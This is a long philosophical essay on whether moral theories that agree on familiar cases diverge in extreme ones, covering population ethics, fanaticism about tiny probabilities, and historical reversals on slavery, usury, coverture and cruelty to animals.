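Alexander's first example is happiness. Scandinavian countries come out happiest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when surveys ask about positive emotions, and African countries when surveys ask how meaningful people find their lives. Yet everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word from clear cases like these, where satisfaction, good moods and meaning rise and fall together. If she later has to compare a Finn who is satisfied with life but seldom cheerful with a Costa Rican who is cheerful but less satisfied, she will have an opinion, but the examples she learned from don't determine it. Another child could learn from the same examples and give the opposite answer. The two might agree on 99.9% of questions about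 happiness and never discover that they mean different things by the word.

Alexander thinks people learn morality in the same way. Everyone starts from verdicts such as that it is bad to steal from the poor and good to give to charity. A utilitarian explains these verdicts by well-being, a religious believer by God's will and a deontologist by rules. Alexander caricatures what each would want if nothing limited them. The utilitarian would fill the universe with "rats on heroin", the believer would have everyone sing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the deontologist would turn everyone into a libertarian.

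Even in familiar cases, the theories agree less than this suggests. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to give to charity, but Singer thinks it is wrong not to, and most people disagree with him. The theories agree more about which acts are better than about how much morality requires.

*Why the tails come apart* (2015) describes the statistical pattern that the title of Alexander's essay refers to: even when two qualities are strongly correlated, the person with the most of one seldom has the most of the other. Players in the NBA, the American professional basketball league, average about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but thousands of taller American men don't play in it. To see why this happens, suppose that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. Perhaps ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence (a standard deviation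 is a typical distance from the average), and about 500 are 3 above. Probably none of the ten is also 2 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, but about eleven of the 500 are, and they will be richer than a typical member of the ten.

Alexander doubts that this pattern fits morality. The person with the strongest arm still has a very good grip, but a religious believer would consider a universe of drugged rats "completely abominable", not the second-best outcome. He prefers a comparison with the trains of the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red Line and the Green Line share a track between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it makes no difference which one a passenger takes. Further on they split, and the passenger ends up in either Richmond or Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

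### What correlated scores would cost

One can check how much the two pictures differ by working out what would happen if moral theories really were like grip and arm strength. Suppose that each of two theories gives every option a score, that the scores on each theory follow a bell curve, and that the two sets of scores are jointly normal with correlation r. If someone picks two options at random, the chance that both theories prefer the same one is

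1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

*The Bivariate Normal Copula* (2009) gives the standard result that Kendall's tau for such scores is (2/π) arcsin(r), and the formula follows from this. Kendall's tau is the chance that two rankings agree about a random pair minus the chance that they disagree. Since the two chances add to 1, the chance of agreement is (1 + tau)/2.

Another way to see this is to imagine a dart thrown at random at a round board with two lines through its centre. The side of the first line on which the dart lands determines which option the first theory ranks higher, and the second line does the same for the second theory. The angle between the lines has a cosine equal to r, and the theories disagree only if the dart lands in one of the two wedges formed by this angle. At r = 0.95 the angle is about 18 degrees, so the two wedges cover about a tenth of the board and the theories agree about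 90% of the time. *Kendall's Tau for Elliptical Distributions* (Lindskog, McNeil and Schmock, 2001) shows that the relation also holds, with slight changes, for a wider family of distributions than bell curves, including some in which extreme scores are much more common.

Agreement on 99.9% of random pairs, the figure Alexander mentions for happiness, would take a correlation of about 0.999995.

Now suppose a follower of the first theory can choose the best of a million options. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected highest score among n draws from a bell curve:

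(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

With a million options, the first theory's favourite scores 4.87 standard deviations above average on that theory. Its score on the second theory is this number multiplied by r, the correlation between the two theories' scores. If r is 0.95, that is 4.62.

| Correlation r | Chance that the theories rank a random pair alike | Average score, on the second theory, of the first theory's favourite | Average score, on the second theory, of its own favourite |
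|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 4.8 | 4.9 |

At r = 0.95, the two theories will often rank different options first, but the first theory's favourite scores about 4.6 on the second, and only about two options in a million score higher. Followers of the second theory would therefore have little reason to object to that option. Even at r = 0.5, the first theory's favourite is in the second's top 1%. Correlated scores alone therefore can't produce an outcome that one theory ranks first and the other ranks near the bottom.

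### When familiar cases leave the weights open

The correlation among familiar options need not hold among extreme ones, though the calculation assumes it does. Suppose two features of an act matter morally: how much pleasure it gives people, and how far it gives them what they want. These mostly go together in everyday life, and they go together exactly in the first three rows of this table. Theory A counts only pleasure, theory B counts only satisfied wants, and theory C weights them equally.

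| Act | Pleasure | Wants | Theory A | Theory B | Theory C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a painful infection | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Bringing a sick friend a meal | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Stealing a bicycle | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Giving a man, against his will, a drug that keeps him in bliss | +10 | −10 | +10 | −10 | 0 |

No one can tell from the first three acts which theory is right, because any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits them perfectly. One such pair is 2 for pleasure and −1 for wants, which makes frustrating people's wants good in itself and gives the forced drug a score of +30. The correlation between theories A and B is 1 over the first three acts, but falls to about −0.5 when the fourth is added.

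Collecting more familiar cases does not help if the two features always occur together in them. In real life they sometimes separate a little, as when someone wants to finish a marathon that hurts. Such cases provide some evidence about the weights, but people's verdicts on them are often too uncertain to reveal a small difference. A preference for simple theories, like the one in the formal model of reflective equilibrium, might rule out theory C but would leave A and B tied. A later section discusses how the same problem can arise when developers train a language model on examples.

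These numbers fit Alexander's train lines much better than they fit his title. They also fit his account of his own reactions. He thinks his morality amounts to following both lines at once, so when they split, he finds each destination repugnant because it is so far from the other. Similarly, someone who has always valued both pleasure and people's wants may recoil both from forcing bliss on a man and from leaving him miserable because he asked for that. Theory C's score of zero doesn't capture this reaction, since it makes forcing the drug on him seem neither good nor bad.

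Alexander says the problem arises only for people who, like him, think ethics depends on what human beings mean by morality. He says anyone who believes in moral facts independent of human opinion can "just do the thing that's actually ethical". But they still have to find out what those facts are. If their only evidence is verdicts on familiar cases, they are no better able than people like Alexander to choose between theories A and B.

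### Creating people

Population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, offers a real example. Total utilitarians want the highest sum of everyone's well-being, while average utilitarians want the highest average. If the number of people is the same in every option, the total is the average multiplied by that number, so the two theories rank the options alike. They can disagree when the number differs. A world of one million people with a well-being of 80 each has a total of 80 million. A world of two million people at 50 each has a total of 100 million but a lower average. Total utilitarians prefer the second world, and average utilitarians prefer the first.

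Alexander mentions a different split, between utilitarians who favour creating many people and those who favour creating none. If a life would contain 70 units of happiness and 20 of suffering, someone who weighs both will count creating it as a gain of 50, while someone who cares only about reducing suffering will count it as a loss of 20. The two would still agree about giving a painkiller to a person who already exists. Alexander thinks utilitarianism works well while creating and destroying people is hard, but that both versions seem awful once it becomes easy.

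Philosophers have evidence besides verdicts on familiar cases. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, repeats a well-known objection to average utilitarianism. Adding a person whose life is neither good nor bad raises the average if it is below zero and lowers it if it is above zero. Whether to create that person could therefore depend on how well off the ancient Egyptians were, which seems irrelevant. The objection rests on a general judgement about what can matter to a choice, and such a judgement may help philosophers choose between theories that fit verdicts on familiar cases equally well. But other general judgements count against total utilitarianism, so philosophers have not settled the question this way.

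Decisions about having children also show that a case can be common without resembling the cases from which people formed their moral theories. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers what would have happened if American women had gone on having at least four children each. The United States would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian might regard the change to smaller families as an enormous loss, though Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that even a utilitarian could dispute this. Theories that agree about theft and charity give very different answers about whether the change was a loss.

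### Tiny chances of enormous value

Barrett compares theories of rational choice to classical mechanics, because both can fail at extremes. His main example is a choice between two donations. One would certainly save a thousand happy lives. The other would pay for research with a one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives, and would otherwise do nothing. According to expected value theory, one should multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest sum. The research is then worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁷, or a billion, lives, which is a million times as many as the first donation would save. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of a large enough good is always better than any modest certainty. Barrett finds this extremely implausible.

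Expected value theory and a more moderate rule that ignores very small chances give nearly the same verdicts on everyday choices. On both, a 90% chance of saving ten people is better than a certainty of saving one. The rules differ only for chances small enough to ignore, and familiar cases do not show how small that is. Barrett lists several proposals. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000, in 1785 the mathematician Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, and in 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton suggested 1 in two quadrillion. The highest of these thresholds is 200 billion times the lowest. On all three, a donor should ignore the research, but a chance of one in a million should be ignored on Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds and not on Monton's.

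One argument against any such threshold begins with a certainty of one life. The probability is then repeatedly multiplied by 0.99 and the number of lives by 10. Each step looks like an improvement, because a slightly lower probability brings ten times as many lives. After 6,000 steps, the chance of success is below one in 10²⁶. If every step was an improvement, and improvements add up, this last gamble is better than the certain life at the start. Barrett replies that the line between chances worth considering and negligible ones is vague. Similarly, removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. His reply seems right, but it gives no guidance for chances near the line.

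Another way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how much a good outcome can count. Barrett objects that the ceiling also affects choices where the chance of success is large. Suppose the research had a 90% chance of producing the 10²⁷ lives. If the good already in the world were close to the ceiling, someone who accepted the ceiling might still have to prefer saving a thousand people for certain.

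Ignoring small chances has costs as well. Barrett describes two boxes and assumes, to keep the numbers simple, a threshold of 5%:

| | 5% chance | 5% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe box | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

Someone who ignores the 5% chance of a million dollars will value the risky box at $20 and the safe one at $109, so she will pay a little extra for the safe one. Suppose she then learns whether the 90% case has occurred. If it has, the risky box is worth $10 more than the safe one. If it hasn't, the risky box has a 50% chance of containing a million dollars, which is far too likely to ignore. Either way, she will pay again to swap the safe box for the risky one, which she could have had at the start without paying anything.

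Fanatics can fall into a worse trap. In one gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite even though every prize is finite. A fanatic who swaps this gamble for a similar but slightly better one, and then sees what the new one pays, will give up any sum to get the first gamble back. Barrett concludes that "no theory in this vicinity is wholly satisfactory" but that moderate theories do better overall.

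A moral theory that differs from its rivals only over extreme possibilities can also overturn verdicts on everyday acts, because those acts might have extreme outcomes. As Barrett points out, nobody can be completely certain that an act has no chance of leading to infinite value. A consistent fanatic would therefore spend her life looking for tiny differences in that chance, whatever she had previously thought about donating to a malaria charity. In physics, by contrast, the energy of a pistol bullet does not depend on what happens near the speed of light.

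### Whether to trust verdicts on extreme cases

All these examples rely on people's reactions to very strange situations, and those reactions may be unreliable. The psychologist Joshua Greene calls a moral problem unfamiliar if it is one "with which we have inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience". *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?*, a set of teaching notes on moral psychology, gives two reasons to suspect that philosophers' examples often meet this definition. Philosophers look for fine distinctions and borderline cases, so they are likely to come across unfamiliar ones. And even experts make systematic errors in their quick judgements in other areas, so some cases that look ordinary may be unfamiliar too.

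According to the notes, it is also difficult to tell which cases are unfamiliar. Few people have seen someone drop a man from a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, but most know what it is like to be betrayed or used, or to have no good option. If everything that matters in the footbridge case is familiar in this way, people's verdict on it may deserve some trust, though one would also have to show that combining the familiar parts does not create something new. But nothing in ordinary life seems to prepare anyone to judge a gamble involving 10²⁷ lives.

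Much depends on whether moral judgement is more like judgement about motion or about grammar. People's intuitions about motion can be wrong, because objects move as they do whatever anyone thinks. It makes much less sense to say that all the speakers of a language are wrong about its grammar. If morality resembles grammar, the idea of an unfamiliar problem may not apply to it. *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* adds that even then philosophers would have to change their methods, since linguists have learned to rely on careful experiments rather than experts' intuitions.

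Barrett accepts that people are bad at thinking about small probabilities, but he reports that his objection to fanaticism grows stronger as he reflects on it. He can also point to the coin gamble, which a fanatic must value above every prize it could yield. This is odd regardless of how well anyone can imagine large numbers.

Distrusting verdicts on extreme cases protects a theory that has implausible consequences there, because critics can no longer use those verdicts as counterexamples. But it does not help anyone choose between theories. In the table of acts, only the forced drug could separate theory A from theory B, and without the verdict on it, both theories fit the three remaining cases.

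One commenter on Alexander's essay concludes that people should keep the world within the range where familiar morality works. Another proposes a cautious rule, which is to score each option under several theories and pick the one whose worst score is highest. This rule favours the meal for a sick friend (worst score +1) over the forced drug (worst score −10). It is sensible when a familiar good act is available, but less helpful when every option is strange, and the answer depends on who draws up the list of theories. People also can't always avoid strange options. A third commenter observes that technology keeps creating them, and gives factory farming as an example.

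### Converging or bargaining

People who now disagree about extreme cases might agree after more thought. Some moral disagreements rest on factual ones. For example, if a believer and an atheist came to agree about whether God exists, they would probably also agree more about what an ideal world contains. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to help people correct mistakes of fact and reasoning, but they doubt that this would bring most people to the same moral view.

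Present agreement between moral theories may be weak evidence that they will agree in the future. Health is useful for almost any goal, so people who equate well-being with pleasure and people who equate it with satisfied preferences both want better hospitals. Once everyone is healthy and technology allows people to pursue narrower goals, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss and the second for something quite different. People may also agree because they have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

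Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk 10 metres will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers towards the same place. If there are moral facts that people can discover, or if human nature limits what anyone could accept on reflection, more reflection might bring people closer together. Nobody has tested this, and the little reflection people have done is weak evidence either way.

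Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to reach a very good future is for some people to converge on the right values and then trade with everyone else. Even if they never agreed, those who want to create many new people and those who mainly want to look after existing ones could divide resources between them, and each group would get much of what it wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that one group could undo these gains by threatening to produce what another group most hates.

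Whether bargaining can help depends on how the theories disagree. If their scores are merely correlated, each side loses little even without a deal. If one side values an outcome at +10 and the other at −10, as in the case of the forced drug, they cannot both gain from producing more of it, though they might trade concessions on other matters. Bargaining also gives a share only to those who can negotiate, which excludes animals and people who do not exist yet, although they have the most at stake in many of these disputes.

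### Rivals and successors

Alexander's argument compares rival theories fitted to the same verdicts, whereas moral correspondence compares an earlier view with a later one. A new theory will retain the old verdicts if its supporters fit it to them, but Alexander's argument gives no reason to expect supporters to do that.

The philosophers of a slave society, for instance, could develop theories A and B while counting only the pleasures and wants of free people. Both theories would permit slave-owning and would disagree only about imagined cases, such as drugs that cause bliss. If a later generation decided that enslaved people count too, they would reverse the verdict on slave-owning whichever theory they held.

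## Historical reversals about everyday conduct

Later generations have reversed earlier verdicts on several everyday practices, including slavery. Medieval Christians thought it a grave sin to charge interest on a loan. English husbands once owned their wives' wages, and English owners could legally torment their own animals. Most people in rich countries now take the opposite view of all four. These were ordinary cases for people who lived with the old verdicts, because they came across such conduct, or the rules about it, all the time.

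### Slavery

When Catholicism began, slavery existed everywhere in the known world, according to Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Development of Moral Teaching*. It was still common in the American South in 1860, when the census counted nearly four million enslaved people, about a third of the population of the slave states. Roughly a quarter of free families there owned at least one person.

According to Noonan's *Development in Moral Doctrine* (1993), the Catholic Church once taught that a Catholic could, without sin, own a woman, sell her or her children, pledge her as security for a loan and beat her for slack work. In 1826 the Jesuits of Maryland owned about 500 people by one churchman's account and about half that number by another's. In 1866, a year after the United States abolished slavery, the Vatican office responsible for doctrine ruled that buying and selling slaves was not contrary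 to natural law.

Defenders of slavery relied heavily on scripture. St Paul had sent the slave Onesimus back to his master, and the French bishop Bossuet wrote in the late seventeenth century that to condemn slavery would be "to condemn the Holy Spirit". Cardinal Juan De Lugo thought slavery went beyond what nature intended but prevented greater evils. Moralists also taught that victors in war could enslave their captives and that the child of an enslaved woman belonged to her owner. In 1841 the American bishop Francis Kenrick argued that even if traders had brought Africans to America unjustly, so much time had passed that those who inherited them now had good title.

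Four German Quakers in Pennsylvania had already attacked this kind of reasoning in 1688. In their petition, which the National Park Service reproduces in *Germantown Friends' First Protest Against Slavery, 1688*, they reminded fellow Quakers to treat others as they want to be treated, "macking no difference of what generation, descent or Colour they are". They argued that Europeans, who were terrified of being captured at sea and sold in Turkey, should not do the same to Africans. They also argued that people who condemn theft must not buy stolen goods, and that many of the Africans had been stolen. Finally, they argued that anyone who separated a wife from her husband and gave her to another man was causing adultery, which Quakers also condemned.

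The local meeting found the question too weighty and referred it to a regional meeting, which sent it on to the Yearly Meeting. The Yearly Meeting took no position. Quakers in the region did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies by an act of 1833. Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish it, in 1888.

Many verdicts on related conduct survived the abolition of slavery. Slave-owners already condemned theft and adultery, and Catholic doctrine already held that masters should treat slaves humanely and that it was good to free them. Even the Tang Code of seventh-century China, which the next section discusses, punished some masters for killing their slaves. Abolition also allowed forced labour as a punishment. The Germantown Quakers excluded "evildoers" from the liberty they demanded, and the constitutional amendment that ended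 American slavery in 1865 makes an exception for convicted criminals.

### Lending at interest

The verdict on lending at interest changed in the opposite direction. Noonan writes that from at least 1150 to 1550, the Church taught that anyone who sought or even hoped for a profit on a loan committed the mortal sin of usury. Any payment above the sum lent was usury, whatever the rate. Three general councils condemned usury, and the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly denied it was a sin should be punished as a heretic.

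Supporters of the ban cited Christ's command to lend without hoping for anything in return. They also had a philosophical argument, which Thomas Aquinas explained in the thirteenth century by comparing money to wine. People can use wine only by drinking it, so a merchant who sold a bottle and then charged extra for its use would be charging twice for the same thing. Aquinas thought people use up money when they spend it, so a lender who demands repayment plus a fee for using the money also charges twice.

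Credit was a normal part of trade, so merchants constantly had to deal with the ban on usury. They could lawfully earn money in other ways, such as by buying a share in a business and accepting some of the risk, and theologians argued about which of these arrangements were disguised loans. Nobody knows how many people committed usury, but theologians unanimously taught that it was wrong, so among them it was an ordinary case in the sense that it was widely agreed upon.

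The ban on charging interest weakened partly through its exceptions. Aquinas allowed a lender to ask for compensation for a loss caused by the loan, and later theologians extended this to profits he could have made elsewhere. John Calvin pointed out in 1545 that a borrower can buy land with the money and live off its produce, though he still thought it wrong to take interest from the poor. England legalised interest of up to 10% in the same year, banned it again in 1552 and legalised it for good in 1571. In *Defence of Usury* (1787), Jeremy Bentham argued that adults of sound mind should be free to borrow on whatever terms they liked.

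Lending at interest was once widely condemned as usury, but today people who open savings accounts hope to profit from a loan to the bank. *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021), a survey of philosophical work on the subject, calls this kind of change demoralization, because people stop treating the conduct as a moral matter. Its other examples include sex outside marriage and interracial marriage. Some earlier verdicts about lending survived. Most people still think that borrowers should repay their debts and that it is wrong to exploit someone who is desperate for money, and "usury" now usually means charging too much interest.

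### A husband's power over his wife

In his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765), the jurist William Blackstone wrote that husband and wife were one person in law. Under coverture, as lawyers called a wife's legal position, her husband owned her wages and movable goods and controlled her land while the marriage lasted. She generally could not make a contract or sue in her own name, and he had the right to custody of their children. Blackstone added that the old law had let a husband give his wife "moderate correction", and that poorer men still claimed this right although judges had come to doubt it.

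Coverture applied to every marriage, and most women married at some point, although rich families could protect a daughter's property by putting it in a trust. But no figures exist on how many husbands took their wives' wages or beat them, and many couples must have shared their money whatever the law allowed.

Blackstone thought the restrictions were mostly for the wife's protection and benefit. Other defenders quoted St Paul's instruction that wives submit to their husbands, or argued that a household needed one head and that separate property would cause quarrels. Critics could point to women such as the writer Caroline Norton, whose husband kept her three sons from her and claimed her earnings. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill called marriage "the only actual bondage known to our law". He argued that modern societies had mostly stopped fixing people's place in life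 at birth, and that the treatment of women was a glaring exception.

New York gave wives control of their own property in 1848. English wives gained the right to keep their earnings in 1870 and nearly all their property in 1882. In 1891, an English court ruled that a husband could not lock up his wife to make her live with him. English judges did not recognise rape within marriage as a crime until 1991, and it was not a crime throughout the United States until 1993.

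People before and after these reforms agreed that husbands and wives should be faithful, support each other and look after their children, and that a man who killed his wife was a murderer. The reforms changed the verdict on what a husband could do to his wife without her consent, which affected daily life in many homes.

### Cruelty to animals

Before 1822, an English court could punish a man for maiming his neighbour's horse, because he had damaged the neighbour's property. If he beat his own horse, he usually committed no crime. Carters and drovers beat animals in the street, and crowds gathered to watch dogs attack a tethered bull.

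A bill to ban bull-baiting failed in the House of Commons by two votes in 1800. One of its opponents, William Windham, objected that rich men who hunted for pleasure had no right to take away the amusements of the poor. In 1822 Parliament made it an offence to beat horses, cattle or sheep cruelly, and in 1835 it extended protection to dogs and outlawed bull-baiting and cockfighting.

The clergyman Humphrey Primatt gave the central argument for reform in 1776: "Pain is pain, whether it be inflicted on man or on beast". Bentham agreed in 1789 that animals' ability to suffer mattered, rather than their ability to reason or talk. He compared the position of animals with that of enslaved people, whose masters had treated skin colour as a reason to torment them.

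The reversal on cruelty to animals is the least clear of the four. Sauer and colleagues say that two hundred years ago the idea of treating animals humanely "was met with ridicule", but that can't have been everyone's reaction. The colonists of Massachusetts had banned cruelty to domestic animals in 1641, and William Hogarth's prints of 1751 showed a boy who tortures a dog growing up to be a murderer. Many people already disapproved of pointless cruelty. They mainly changed their minds about cruelty as entertainment and about whether an owner could treat his animals as he pleased. Most people went on thinking it acceptable to kill animals for food and make them work, and hunting foxes with dogs remained legal in England until 2005. Norcross's argument about factory farming, discussed earlier, starts from the verdict against cruelty that the reformers helped to establish.

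The changes therefore went in different directions. Slavery, a husband's power over his wife and cruelty to animals went from permitted to forbidden, while lending at interest went from forbidden to permitted. Noonan also describes how persecuting heretics went from a duty to a wrong. For over 1,200 years, Catholic teachers denied heretics religious liberty and came to expect rulers to wipe them out, but in 1965 the Second Vatican Council declared that everyone had a right to religious freedom.

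### Old concepts and new ones

All these changes overturned verdicts, but the principles behind those verdicts may have survived. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, argues that people make progress in their moral beliefs by deepening their understanding of concepts they already have. If reformers used completely new moral concepts, she thinks, their insights could not spread. So on her view, past societies went wrong because they refused to examine what they were doing, not because they lacked a moral idea. As Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) explains her view, people may come to see more clearly what a concept such as equality means and to whom it applies.

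The Quaker meetings of 1688 fit this account well. They already accepted the Golden Rule and the ban on theft, but they passed along the petition against slavery instead of deciding what those principles implied for it. The ban on interest fits less well, because theologians examined lending in great detail for centuries and continued to condemn charging interest.

Other philosophers think moral progress sometimes requires new concepts. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* on Matthew Congdon's book *Moral Articulation* lists the concepts of genocide, racism, hate speech and sexual harassment as his examples. Activists at Cornell University began using the term "sexual harassment" in 1975. Before that, a secretary whose boss kept touching her could call him a pest, but she had no word that connected her experience to that of thousands of other women. Sauer and colleagues count the concept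 as an advance because it helps people recognise this kind of injustice and explain it to others.

Moody-Adams could reply that people can explain sexual harassment in terms of familiar ideas such as coercion and unfairness. They can, which is probably why the concept spread so quickly. But someone could understand both ideas without noticing that the experiences now called sexual harassment had anything in common. The disagreement is partly about how different a concept must be from existing ones to count as new. On either view, people could keep an old principle against coercion while changing their verdict on behaviour that was common in offices.

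Critics also doubt that insight comes first. *The dynamics of moral progress* agrees that beliefs and practices influence each other, but argues that the main cause of moral progress is change in people's social and economic conditions and in what they are able to know. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* challenges Moody-Adams's view that people improve their practices by acting on insights they have already gained. The critics' view is plausible for lending, where growing trade put constant pressure on the ban, but less plausible for the Germantown Quakers, who condemned slavery while the colony around them was still acquiring slaves.

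### Moral revolutions

Some philosophers compare large moral changes to Kuhn's scientific revolutions, in which one framework, or paradigm, replaces another. Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, trace the comparison to a 1974 article by Kathryn Parsons, who distinguished reform within a moral paradigm from a move to an incompatible one. Her main example was the American women's movement of the nineteenth century. Robert Baker has since developed the idea furthest. He thinks a moral revolution turns something acceptable into something deplorable, or the reverse, and changes people's standards so much that the old view comes to seem unthinkable.

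If that is right, moral correspondence fails badly in a revolution, because people give up both the verdict and the standards that supported it. But Palmer and Schagrin argued in 1978 that the comparison with scientific revolutions fails because morality has no equivalent of anomalies. In Kuhn's account, anomalies are results that the accepted theory cannot explain, and a scientific crisis begins with them. Nigel Pleasants replied that Palmer and Schagrin's idea of normal science was too strict. He thinks the moral counterpart of a paradigm is the everyday moral practice that ordinary people share.

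His reply makes it easier to say what a moral paradigm is, but harder to find an anomaly. The suffering of enslaved people was in plain view, and defenders of slavery had explanations for it. The two sides also sometimes judged by the same standards. The Germantown petitioners appealed to principles their readers accepted, and a modern reader can easily follow the argument. Abolition changed people's verdicts enormously, but this argument for it did not depend on a new standard.

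Philosophers also disagree about which changes count as revolutions. Pleasants classifies extending an existing concept to new objects or acts as ordinary change within a paradigm. But Allen Buchanan calls the recognition that animals have moral standing, meaning that their interests count in their own right, "a true moral-conceptual revolution". He thinks a change in which beings have moral standing is as deep as moral change can be. Pleasants's definition would make the same recognition an extension of the old morality, so whether a change is called a revolution does not determine how much of the earlier view survived.

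### When is a change only a change of scope?

A change of scope applies an accepted principle to beings or acts it had not covered before. Abolition looks like an example, since people who already applied the Golden Rule to their neighbours began to apply it to the people they had enslaved. But almost any moral change can be described this way, by saying that people always believed in treating others fairly and only changed their minds about what fairness requires. Even the acceptance of interest would then count as a change of scope, because people still think lenders should not exploit borrowers and have only realised that most interest is not exploitative.

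Catholic writers have had strong reasons to redescribe such changes. Noonan reports that Bossuet and the American writer Orestes Brownson denied that Church teaching had ever really changed, and thought the Church had only found better ways to express it. Noonan says that in each of his cases, the Church replaced one principle with another that was already part of Christian teaching. The idea that victors may enslave their captives gave way to St Paul's statement that in Christ there is "neither free nor slave". The idea that a loan gives no right to profit gave way to the view that one should evaluate the lender rather than the loan. First Things' *Development or Reversal?*, a review of Noonan's later book on these changes, says that he regards many of them as an about-face.

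Any tradition with enough principles will have one that supports a new verdict. If finding one afterwards were enough to show that principles survive, no change could ever count as the loss of a principle, and we would learn nothing about history from that claim.

One way to check such a claim is to see whether texts from before the change stated the principle in general terms. The test requires a text that defenders of the old verdict also accepted, and a principle specific enough to bear on the disputed conduct. "Act justly" is too vague to settle any case because it would pass in every one. Exceptions in the same text also matter. If an author states a rule and then exempts husbands from it, the reformer who removes the exemption is changing the author's principle.

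| Practice | Text from before the change | Did it state the reformers' principle in general terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Slavery | The Golden Rule in Matthew's Gospel | Yes, it covers people without exception |
| Husbands' power | John Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) | Partly: men are naturally free and equal, but husbands have the final say in matters that concern both spouses |
| Cruelty to animals | Aquinas on why scripture forbids it | No, he says the purpose is to stop people becoming cruel to one another |
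| Lending at interest | Gratian's *Decretum* (about 1140), a collection of church law | No, it states the opposing principle in general terms |

Of these reversals, the one on slavery best preserves earlier verdicts on ordinary cases, but even this result needs qualification. In 1822 the South Carolina minister Richard Furman defended slavery as compatible with the Golden Rule. He argued that a father may want his son to obey him, but the rule does not require the father to obey his son. In his view, a master only had to treat his slaves as he would reasonably want to be treated in their position. The rule alone did not refute this argument. Reformers also had to show that enslavement itself was unjust, which is why the Germantown argument about theft was so useful.

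General wording does not prove that the author meant it generally, either. In the *Dred Scott* case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney, a defender of slavery, considered the statement in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. He admitted that the words "would seem to embrace the whole human family", but insisted that the founders had not intended to include enslaved Africans. Abolitionists arguably kept the principle as written, though it may not have been the one the founders had in mind.

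On this test, the change about interest went beyond scope, because people gave up the principle itself. The Church had stated in general terms that lenders must take nothing above the sum they lent. Noonan notes that one can still formally keep this principle by saying that a lender needs a just title to any profit. But people now assume that every lender has such a title, so the rule no longer forbids anything it was designed to forbid.

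The test can't settle every dispute, because someone who searches enough old books will probably find a sentence that supports their view. It works best when people agree on which text to use before they look at what it contains. In physics, predictions have tended to outlast theories, but with slavery a principle, the Golden Rule, outlasted the verdict that people could own slaves.

### Williams's argument that there are more reversals to come

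Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day societies are probably making mistakes as serious as slavery. By a moral catastrophe he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of a society share responsibility. He notes that nearly every past society discriminated brutally, fought unnecessary wars or used torture, and that many of those involved sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Hundreds of generations have thought their values were correct, so it would be surprising if the present one were the first to be right.

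Williams adds that people today could go wrong in many ways, for example about animals, prisons, abortion or global poverty. If someone is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that society is not making a catastrophic mistake, the chance that society has avoided a catastrophic mistake on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. If instead no two of the mistakes could occur together, the chance would fall to 25%. If they all had the same cause and always occurred together, it would be 95%.

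Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his account of past societies is largely his own impression. He also assumes that there are moral facts about which a whole society can be mistaken. A further weakness is that his historical argument uses present-day values to condemn the Romans and then concludes that those values are probably defective. The argument is not self-defeating, however, because slavery could be wrong even if modern people are badly mistaken about something else. And if societies contradict one another on serious questions, most of them must be wrong about something, whichever is right.

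Moral correspondence could survive many of these reversals. A society that keeps slaves may still be right about theft, promises and the care of children, so most of its verdicts can be sound even while it is guilty of a catastrophe. But Williams's argument undermines the assurance that the remaining mistakes concern rare or trivial conduct. Eating meat and sending people to prison are both common, and either could be among them.

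### Does argument bring agreement?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that people once disagreed about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights as stubbornly as they now disagree about other questions, and that moral argument helped to end those disagreements. He expects that fully rational people would also come to agree on today's disputes, and he thinks the best explanation of this tendency is that there are moral truths to discover.

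Smith and Williams could both be right, since a society might be making a terrible mistake that argument will eventually correct. But if Smith is right, verdicts that people have already tested in open argument should be more likely to last than those nobody has examined. This would give some support to moral correspondence as a forecast, at least for tested verdicts.

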